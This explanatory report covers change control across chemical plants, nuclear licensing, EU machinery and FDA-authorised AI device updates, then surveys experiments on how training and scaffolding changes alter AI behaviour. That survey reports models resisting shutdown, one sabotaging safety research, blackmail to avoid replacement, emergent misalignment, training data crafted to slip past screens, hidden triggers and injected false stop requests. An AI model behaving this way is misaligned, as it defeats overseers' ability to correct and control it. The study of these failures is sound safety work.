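A procedure for this reboiler should have required operators to open the propane valves before the hot water valves. Williams had only a generic start-up procedure, last revised in 1996, which was written for reboilers with the process fluid inside the tubes. In these reboilers the propane was outside the tubes, so an operator who followed the generic steps might have heated a closed shell. OSHA proposed a $70,000 fine for the missing procedures but later reduced it to $7,000.

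Even a good procedure would have been a weak defence on its own. The CSB's "hierarchy of controls" ranks safeguards by how much they depend on people. The best option is to remove the hazard. At Geismar, staff could have drained the standby reboiler and bolted a solid metal plate into each pipe to keep propane out. Passive safeguards, which have no moving parts, come next, followed by active ones such as relief valves. Procedures and car seals come last. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-funded body, suggests assuming that a relief valve fails once in 100 demands and a car seal once in ten. The 2011 team's judgement of "improbable" would therefore have been doubtful even with both seals in place.

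After the accident, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler. The CSB also asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), whose Standard 521 covers pressure relief, to require a relief device wherever the pressure could exceed the design code's limit. Lyon (2024) reported in *Board Action Report* that the new edition cautions against relying on procedures alone but does not require the device. The CSB also asked API to define "standby" and "out-of-service". According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the standard instead tells owners to define their own relief requirements for each state. The Board accepted both responses as alternatives to what it had requested.

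### Is a revalidation a second check?

PHA revalidations every five years are less likely to catch a missed hazard if teams accept the existing record instead of checking independently. If each study misses a hazard like this one 30% of the time, three independent studies would all miss it 2.7% of the time. But if the second and third teams accept the existing record half the time, each would repeat an earlier miss with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. All three studies would then miss the hazard with a probability of 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 13%. This is the same problem as the shared failures of the probes at Taum Sauk.

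In *Revalidating Process Hazard Analysis*, a Chemical Processing podcast, process-safety consultant Trish Kerin warns that teams assume their predecessors were clever people who must have got it right, so they go through the old report agreeing with it. Kerin wants them to ask what evidence shows that each entry is still true.

Geismar supports both views. The 2006 team found a hazard that the 2001 reviews had missed, as a second check is supposed to. The 2011 team then accepted a false record, which made matters worse because the study now listed a safeguard that did not exist.

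The usual remedy for a doubtful study is to redo it from scratch. *Best Practices for PHA Revalidations* (Bridges, Tew and Massello, 2018) recommends this when the earlier team lacked the right members or used too simple a method for a complex process. Redoing a study can be expensive; Kerin mentions eight people in a room for three weeks. It might not have helped in 2011, since a new team with the same tracking system could have copied the same false entry. Bringing in an outsider may not help either. The contractor who led the 2006 study had no stake in the earlier reviews but did not know how the plant ran.

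A different rule from Bridges and colleagues would have been more useful. If a company has carried out a recommendation but has no change review for it, the revalidation team must treat it as an uncontrolled change and examine it. The 2011 team used the plant's database of change reviews, which had no entry for the car seals, so under this rule it would have examined them. Similar advice was available when Williams fitted the valves. Part of a chapter in Frank and Whittle's *Revalidating Process Hazard Analyses* (2001) covers finding undocumented changes through interviews, maintenance records and purchasing records. A revalidation is independent only to the extent that the team uses evidence the previous reviewers did not write. At Geismar, a walk to the reboilers would have provided that evidence.

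### Measuring the quality of reviews

Companies usually measure change reviews by counting them. EHS Daily Advisor, reporting on an OSHA survey of sites in its Voluntary Protection Program, lists the common measures as the numbers of overdue, approved and open reviews, and the number performed each month. Managers had approved the 2001 review, so it was a success by these measures.

The CSB asked Williams to measure whether staff carried out a change review for every change that needed one, and how good and complete each review was. It asked for similar measures of pre-startup reviews and procedures, and of whether staff completed recommendations effectively and on time. It also wanted an independent expert to assess these programmes at least every three years and to go beyond the ordinary compliance audit.

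A clerk could count the reviews approved after start-up and the forms with blanks, and the 2001 paperwork would have failed both checks. Judging whether the answers on the forms are right takes more work, but a company can do it by sampling. If one in ten completed recommendations had been carried out wrongly, an auditor who compared 20 of them with the actual equipment would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

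According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017), Williams reported in April 2017 that it had introduced 20 measures, and the Board closed the recommendation that June. The summary does not explain how any of these measures assesses the quality of a review. The Board also closed the recommendation on independent assessments in June. As evidence, the summary cites an April 2016 audit by a consulting firm and a new rule that outside experts must lead the plant's audits. The 2016 audit included on-site observations, but it followed OSHA's and the EPA's compliance protocols and took place six months before the Board asked for a more thorough assessment.

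## Which changes need outside approval: nuclear plants, machinery and AI medical devices

Williams approved its own valves at Geismar, as the American chemical rule allows. Other regulators want to see some changes before a company makes them, so they need a way to separate these from the many they don't need to see. The method differs for American nuclear plants, machinery in the European Union and AI medical devices in the United States.

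### Screening at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it has to withstand and the calculations showing that it can. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out which departures from the report an operator may make without a licence amendment. The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling it, or an evaluation showing that it will work. Editing a calculation can therefore count as a change even if the plant itself is not modified.

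If a change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence, the operator must apply for a licence amendment. Otherwise the operator usually screens the change first. According to NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, the operator checks whether the change could have an adverse effect on a design function, on how the plant performs it, or on the analysis behind it. A change with any adverse effect, however small, goes forward for evaluation, even if it also has good effects. An equivalent replacement that does not affect the design functions needs no evaluation and is the nuclear counterpart of a replacement in kind.

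A design function includes the conditions under which the equipment has to work, such as response times. The bigger pump in the earlier tank example would need an evaluation because it shortens the time available for the shutdown. The manual also warns about indirect effects. New bearings can stop a pump from performing as the safety report describes, but the report may not mention bearings, so an engineer who only searched for that word would miss the effect.

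Screening still depends on the operator's judgement. The Geismar reviewers answered that the new valves needed no hazard analysis. If reviewers at a nuclear plant made the same mistake, they might screen out a dangerous change, and the NRC would never receive an application. NRC inspectors partly address this risk by reading screening records and checking the reasoning. For changes that go on to a full evaluation, the operator must record why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

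### Eight criteria

The operator evaluates the remaining changes against eight criteria and needs a licence amendment if a change meets any of them.

| | The change would | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a known accident more than minimally more frequent | The accident moves into a more frequent class |
| 2 | Make a failure of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Stress in a pipe exceeds the limit in the design code |
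| 3 | Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | People near the site could receive a much higher dose |
| 4 | Make the consequences of an equipment failure more than minimally worse | A failed filter releases more radioactive material |
| 5 | Make a different type of accident possible | Radioactive material gains a new escape route |
| 6 | Make an equipment failure with a different result possible | One fault disables several channels at once |
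| 7 | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The fuel's metal casing may run hotter |
| 8 | Depart from the method of analysis in the safety report | Engineers calculate doses in a new way |

NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018) describes these criteria as a threshold for regulatory review, so a change that meets none of them is not necessarily safe. The operator's engineers are supposed to find a change acceptable before applying the criteria.

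### How much is minimal?

NRC (1999) revised the rule to add the word "minimal". The agency reasoned that the original safety analyses were cautious enough that a small increase in risk would not have changed the decision to license the plant.

For radiation doses, the test is numerical. If D is the calculated dose before the change and L is the legal limit, the dose may rise by at most:

0.1 × (L − D)

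The new dose must also stay within the guideline that NRC staff use for that type of accident. The inspection manual gives these examples, in rem, an older unit of radiation dose:

| Accident | Before | After | Largest increase allowed | Staff guideline | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled fuel | 50 | 70 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Burst steam generator tube | 25 | 29 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
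| Mishandled fuel | 25 | 65 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, dose in control room | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | – | Yes |

The third plant ends up with a lower dose than the first but needs approval because its dose rises by more.

However, the rule limits each increase more tightly than the total, because the operator measures each one from the latest version of the safety report, which includes the effects of earlier changes made without approval. The third plant could therefore raise its dose from 25 to 52 with one change and from 52 to 65 with another, without needing approval for either. The two changes would have to be separate, since the operator must evaluate linked parts of a change together, and the guideline would stop the dose rising above 75.

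There is no such formula for the first two criteria. An increase in accident frequency counts if engineers can discern it and attribute it to the change. Replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one is usually minimal if the new valve meets the same requirements and the existing analysis covers any new ways it can fail. Removing redundancy that the operator had committed to keep is more than minimal. Under this test, the change at Taum Sauk from "either probe" to "both probes" would have needed approval if the operator had committed in its safety report that one probe would be enough.

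A nuclear plant's operator may not offset one effect of a change against another. Suppose a company halves the number of demands on a tank's overfill trip but lets the trip's PFDavg double. Overflows would be as frequent as before, but at a nuclear plant the less reliable trip would still need approval.

### A digital protection system

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement reaches a dangerous value. Suppose the system has four separate analogue channels, any two of which can trip the reactor, and the operator wants to replace them with four digital units that run the same program.

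If each of the four channels has a 1% chance of being out of action, and the channels fail independently, the chance that at least three are out at once is about four in a million. But if the program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fault that blocks all four channels when the reactor needs them, that fault alone is 25 times as likely as the combined hardware failures. Adding a fifth unit with the same program would not reduce that risk. It would also be hard to show by testing that the risk is lower, because engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 10,000.

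The upgrade goes to a full evaluation because new software may fail in new ways. The second criterion is whether a failure becomes more likely. The sixth, whether a failure could have a different result from any in the safety report, is harder to satisfy. If the report assumes that one channel may fail while the others work, it does not cover the result of a fault in all four.

For many digital upgrades, the operator can address both criteria by showing that the likelihood of a common software fault is "sufficiently low". The 2018 guidance defines this as much lower than the likelihood of the single failures that the report considers, and comparable to that of common faults it leaves out, such as design flaws and calibration errors. If the operator can show this, the evaluation need not consider the fault's effects.

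The argument can be qualitative, based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, thorough testing of a very simple device may compensate for a short service record. This is practical, but the operator must reach a yes-or-no conclusion about a probability it usually cannot measure. NRC inspectors had already found inconsistencies in how operators carried out and documented engineering evaluations of digital changes.

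The 2018 guidance is useful for something like a pair of digital controllers for cooling equipment. It is not meant for replacing a whole reactor protection system or its internal logic, because such changes would probably raise further issues. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, later incorporated the 2018 guidance into its own, NEI (2020).

The operator in the example would therefore probably need a licence amendment. NRC (2024) contains the criteria agency staff use to review common faults in digital control systems, which cover how the whole plant would respond. A common fault would matter less if a separate system, with different software or none, could still shut down the reactor in time.

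### The proposal of July 2026

The NRC proposes to relax section 50.59 in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that follows a May 2025 presidential order to revise the agency's regulations. Operators could also satisfy the first two criteria with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how accidents develop and how likely each sequence is. They would have to show that the change barely increases the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. The model would have to cover the change fully and have been acceptable in an earlier application that the NRC approved. The operator would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection.

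The NRC argues that risk figures would make decisions more consistent and focus attention on the changes that matter most. In 1999 it declined to use them this way because section 50.59 dealt with the accidents a plant was designed to withstand, while the risk figures also covered more severe ones. A single total can also hide offsetting effects, as with the less reliable trip on the tank that receives fewer demands. The requirement to maintain margins and layers of protection should catch some of these cases. A risk model would be less help with the digital protection system, because the result would depend heavily on the figure assumed for a common software fault.

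The proposal would also loosen the eighth criterion. At present, an operator needs approval for a new method of analysis unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC could instead approve the operator's programme for checking a particular kind of analysis and estimating its uncertainty. The operator could then adopt new methods that passed the programme's tests.

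Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was not yet final in late October, when gHale described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order (*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

### Machinery in the European Union

A manufacturer that sells a machine in the European Union assesses it against safety requirements, declares that it conforms and attaches the CE mark. Most machines don't need approval from an outside body. After a modification, somebody may have to repeat the assessment and take responsibility for the result.

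The old Machinery Directive gave little help. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, it indicated that a "substantial modification" could require a new CE mark but left manufacturers, system integrators and safety experts to judge which modifications were substantial. Its replacement, Regulation 2023/1230, defines the term in Article 3(16). A modification is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

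- Somebody makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary: either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

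The first three match the short version that item, a components manufacturer, gives on its blog. The fourth narrows the definition considerably.

For example, a factory robot might have a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the arm when a person walks through them. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.48 metres in that time, so a curtain 0.6 metres from the arm is far enough away. The factory then installs software that makes the arm move faster, and it now takes 0.5 seconds to stop. A person can cover 0.8 metres in that time, so they can reach the arm while it is still moving.

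The update is digital, the manufacturer did not plan it, and it has increased the risk, so whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on how the factory deals with that risk. If the factory only moves the curtain to a distance of one metre, the modification is not substantial, because the factory has added no protective device and has not changed the safety control system. If there is no room to move the curtain, the factory might add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller to slow the arm when somebody approaches, which would make the modification substantial.

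The regulation also defines a safety component as physical or digital, and expressly includes software (EUR-Lex). *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch industry association FME, has a flowchart for classifying changes, with a separate branch for digital modifications and safety components.

Under Article 18, whoever makes a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer. Automation Trader's *The end of the Machinery Directive* explains that this person or company must carry out a full risk assessment, issue a new CE declaration and accept legal liability for the equipment. If the machine belongs to a larger assembly, the duties can be limited to the part the modification affects. An outside body must take part only for certain listed categories, including safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve.

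This makes responsibility clear but gives the factory a reason to decide that a modification is not substantial. Factories submit no equivalent of the summaries that nuclear operators send to the NRC, so an authority may learn of a wrong decision only after an inspection or an accident. For most machines, nobody outside the manufacturer reviews in advance which later modifications it has "planned".

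The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the first published text. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* confirms that the old directive remains in force until then.

### Approving changes to AI medical devices in advance

Medical software that learns from data is awkward to regulate one change at a time, because its manufacturer may want to retrain it every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore approve some future changes when it authorises the device, based on a predetermined change control plan in which the manufacturer describes them. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plan for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

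Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets manufacturers make changes without another submission if the changes are consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects. This guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new types of low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices.

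A plan has three parts. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including how it will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate performance and update devices in use. The **impact assessment** assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce those risks. The guidance also covers traceability between the first two parts, so that a reviewer can see which tests apply to each planned change.

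### A plan for a hospital alarm

The FDA's example scenarios include patient monitoring software. A hypothetical product of this kind reads a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to deteriorate. It detects 90% of these episodes, but it produces so many false alarms that nurses have begun to ignore them. The manufacturer wants to retrain it twice a year on new hospital records.

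The description of modifications would limit the plan to retraining with the same three inputs, for adult patients in intensive care, to reduce false alarms. The protocol could set these limits for each new version:

- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 85%, both overall and for patients over 80.
- The new version must produce fewer false alarms than the current one on the same test records.
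- The test records must come from patients whose data the manufacturer did not use in training.

The impact assessment would consider, among other things, whether the software might reduce false alarms by missing patients with unusual symptoms.

Suppose the first retrained version produces fewer false alarms and detects 455 of 500 episodes, or 91%. The confidence interval runs from about 88.5% to 93.5%, so the version passes overall. Among patients over 80, it detects 44 of 50 episodes, or 88%, but with so few episodes the interval starts at about 79%, so the version fails. To pass at the same detection rate, the manufacturer would need about 450 episodes from patients over 80. It cannot release this version under the plan until it has them.

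Suppose the manufacturer finds that the software can predict deterioration an hour ahead and wants to advertise this, or wants to sell the product for children or add a fourth input. The plan covers none of these changes, however well the new version performs, so the manufacturer would have to use the FDA's ordinary rules on device modifications to decide whether each one needs a new submission. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a modification. Changing the plan itself, for example by lowering the 85% limit, would normally require the FDA's approval too.

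### Who sets the limits?

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, before the manufacturer can use either, to make sure that the device will remain safe and effective. This is its answer to the objection that the manufacturer proposes its own limits and then decides whether it has met them. Section 515C also lets the agency require performance standards for changes made under a plan, and notification if the device does not work as intended. Most machinery receives less outside control than this.

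It helps only if the limits are good, and limits that look reasonable can be weak. Suppose an inadequate version has a 2.5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh records, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same records would change this figure, but the developers could then gradually fit the software to the test. A sound protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts and require new test records from time to time.

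Like the radiation doses at a nuclear plant, performance can drift if a limit compares each version only with the previous one. If the limit lets every update lower the episode detection rate by two percentage points, ten updates could reduce it from 90% to 70%. The fixed 85% limit in the example prevents this.

The FDA reported strong interest in these plans in 2024, but that does not show how well the limits work once manufacturers release updates. A plan also covers only the manufacturer's own modifications. If a hospital replaces its blood pressure monitors with a model that reads slightly higher, the unchanged alarm software may begin to miss patients.

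## Experiments on what changes to AI models and their scaffolding do to tested behaviour

An update meant to change how a general-purpose AI model writes code can also change how it answers medical questions or operates other software. This makes it harder to list what to test after an update than it is for a single-purpose device such as a hospital alarm. Researchers have studied the problem by changing a model's training, its instructions or its scaffolding (the tools, memory, permissions and standing instructions that make a model into a working system) and comparing its behaviour before and after.

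A language model computes its answers from weights, often billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on text. Fine-tuning alters the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. When six overfill trips shared one block of code, an engineer could find the affected tanks by reading the program. Engineers have no comparable way to find which behaviours a change to a language model will affect. Each behaviour depends on many weights, and the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so a small change can also alter behaviours very different from the one it targets.

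### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on even harmless data could make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later experiments found stranger effects.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to their abstract, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

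*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports three training runs on insecure code, each measured at two points. Between 1.75% and 5.25% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the unmodified model. The uncertainty intervals were wide, and four of the six reached zero. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes experiments at Imperial College London in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports produced higher rates of misalignment than training on insecure code.

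The behaviour can also carry over into practical work. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

OpenAI researchers offer a partial explanation. They found an internal pattern that becomes more active when a model behaves this way, and they could make the model more or less aligned by adjusting it directly. If training on insecure code strengthens a pattern that many kinds of answer share, the training will affect all of them, much as the edit to the shared block delayed all six trips.

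Training meant to improve a model can have side effects too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b through several stages of training in how to behave. The model lied less often on factual questions after the early stages, but almost as often as at the start after the last one, so a test result from before that stage would have been out of date. Subtle misalignment rose from 1.0% of answers in the original model to between 15.0% and 40.5%, depending on how the researchers had presented the rules. Some of these answers were only politically sensitive, and none of the models showed extreme misalignment.

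### Predicting side effects from the data

An impact analysis before each update would be very useful here. For fine-tuning, the obvious method is to read the training data.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searched for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that looked ordinary but changed a small model's behaviour in one of eight ways, such as making it resist shutdown or threaten the user. The software found 6,575 such datasets. One consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

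The team then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who had to pick a side effect from the list of eight. Most datasets had several side effects, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading AI model, was right 86% of the time.

Both scores are less impressive than they look, because about 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Always giving that answer would probably have scored slightly higher than the experts did, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often. If only the side effect that the search had aimed for counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the experts 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

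The high rate of shutdown resistance may be partly an artefact. Ye and colleagues believe fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original often answered with disclaimers or refused to answer. The side effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets, and 53% of those whose effects were hardest to predict, also affected all five other models tested, the largest of which was about eight times the size of the first model.

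Companies also screen training data with software. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a screen similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. They told a Claude model to write training data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

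The contest was deliberately one-sided, since ordinary developers do not try to fool the screen and Anthropic has other defences. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how often harmful data gets through by accident. They do show that passing the screen is weak evidence of safety if someone has revised the data until it passed. Similarly, a retrained hospital alarm may pass its test by luck if the manufacturer tries enough versions.

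### Harmless data that strengthens a hidden fault

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used lists of numbers to show that even a perfect test of one dataset would not establish what happens when a developer combines that dataset with another.

Researchers told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users and trained another copy on the mixture. That copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

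Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a simplified version needs only two numbers. Let a be the strength of the link that training creates between German and lists of numbers, and b the strength of the link between German and the name Michael. Every one of the 5,000 original examples has both features, so they determine only the total:

a + b = 1

Training might settle on a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The model would then have hardly any tendency towards German when Michael asks an ordinary question with no list of numbers in it. The added lists have no connection with Michael or with German, so training on them pushes a down to zero, and b has to rise to 1, which makes the model rely on the name.

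Longer training alone did not explain the effect. A model trained on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave no German answers. In a set of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking copy, and zero when all or none did.

The team found the same effect with behaviour more harmful than answering in German. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating, each paired with an instruction to cheat. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to confine the bad behaviour to conversations that contain the instruction. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When the researchers mixed in well-behaved examples paired with a normal instruction, the rate under the cheating instruction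 rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal instruction did not change, so a test that used only that instruction would have missed the increase.

The experiments used small language models, and the effect depends on a marker, such as the name, that appears only in the bad data. The added data also has to resemble the bad data; unrelated material did not produce the effect by itself. But developers routinely mix data from several sources, and each source may well have its own format. At American nuclear plants, the operator has to evaluate linked parts of a change together, and these experiments are a good argument for applying that rule to training data.

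### How easily training restores good behaviour

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports that OpenAI's researchers completely removed emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on only 200 correct examples. By monitoring a pattern inside the model, they could also detect trouble when only 5% of the training data was wrong, before the model's answers showed any sign of it.

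Corrective training can reduce misalignment even when it doesn't match the original cause. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 ways of making a model misaligned with 12 kinds of corrective training. Misalignment was low after most kinds of correction, whatever had caused it. The result was similar for three models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general ability. Anthropic notes that the study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The lie rate of gpt-oss-20b fell and then rose again, which is a reason to test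 this.

A correction may also work only under test conditions. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), three common remedies, including inoculation prompting, suppressed emergent misalignment in the standard evaluation, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original training. The monthly test at Buncefield had a similar weakness, because the technician began by lifting the lever out of the position that disabled the switch.

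### Telling a model to allow shutdown

Developers can also change an AI system by editing its instructions, without changing its weights. The experiments most directly relevant to safety functions test whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, stop when told to.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got around the script and answered more problems. Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell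 to 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Palisade also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A developer might have expected the opposite, since the system prompt normally holds rules that users should not override.

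Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the cause might be unclear instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times with each wording:

| Instruction | Asked for the next problem at once, allowing shutdown |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Shutdown may happen, and the model must comply | 84% |
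| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The test counted any action other than compliance as a failure, even an attempt to submit answers early, so the first figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged its shutdown 93% of the time. Palisade counted only successful resistance. The clearest wording also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. When the shutdown came after the task was finished, all three models complied every time, even with the original instructions.

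Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to complete their task and could not tell which instruction took priority. They did not rule out a drive for self-preservation but thought the test provided little evidence of one. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle.

Several readers disagreed in the comments on the article. One thought the original instructions were not very ambiguous, and compared the model to someone who is told to take a quiz but to hand over their pen if asked, and who hides the pen instead. Another argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so models will tend to avoid it whether or not they value survival, and an explicit instruction corrects only one instance of this. A third pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement,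 even when they had no goal that conflicted with the company's.

The control in which the shutdown came after the task favours DeepMind's explanation of this particular test, but not a general claim that models have no such drive. The dispute matters less for change control than both teams' finding that a sentence or two could change the rate by tens of percentage points. In Palisade's tests, the same instruction worked on GPT-5 and o3 but largely failed on Grok 4. An instruction to allow shutdown is therefore part of the safety function, and anyone who rewrites it, moves it or uses it with a different model has changed that function. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

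Results from maths problems may not hold in other settings. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported on a robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

### A way to check who is asking

An agent that always stops when it reads the word "stop" is easy to disrupt, because anyone can put that word into a file the agent will read. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) studied both this error and the reverse, in which an agent fails to stop when a trusted operator asks. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of agents doing programming work, then recorded what each of seven models did next. The main experiment had 63,000 tests. The scaffolding named a trusted operator and gave the model a tool to check the operator's digital signature.

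The team had also run a smaller version without any of this, and had hidden false stop requests in data that the agents read during their tasks. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands:

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a false request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
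| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models had the same trade-off as the probes at Taum Sauk, between missing real requests to stop and stopping for false ones. Gemini nearly always stopped when it should have, but it usually stopped for false requests as well. Qwen never stopped for a false request, but it ignored almost half of the real ones. Scaffolding can make a large difference, since Fable 5 went from ignoring nearly a quarter of the requests to ignoring none when its scaffolding changed.

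The wording of the request also affected how often models ignored it. Without the check, models ignored 31.1% of requests that gave a nearly exhausted computing budget as the reason, but only 3.1% of those that mentioned a human overseer. Some models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. In the main experiment, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

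Even with the signature check, models failed to stop in 1.4% of tests on a set of recorded sessions with real developers, and most of those failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the version without it also lacked the named operator and a reminder to verify. Two AI judges rated the Terminal-Bench transcripts as almost certainly tests, so the tested models may also have recognised them as tests and behaved differently than they would in ordinary use.

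### Tools, teams and shared notes

Scaffolding affects a model's abilities as well as its safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a company relaxes its precautions because a test found that a model cannot do something dangerous, it has shown that the model lacks the ability only in the setup it tested.

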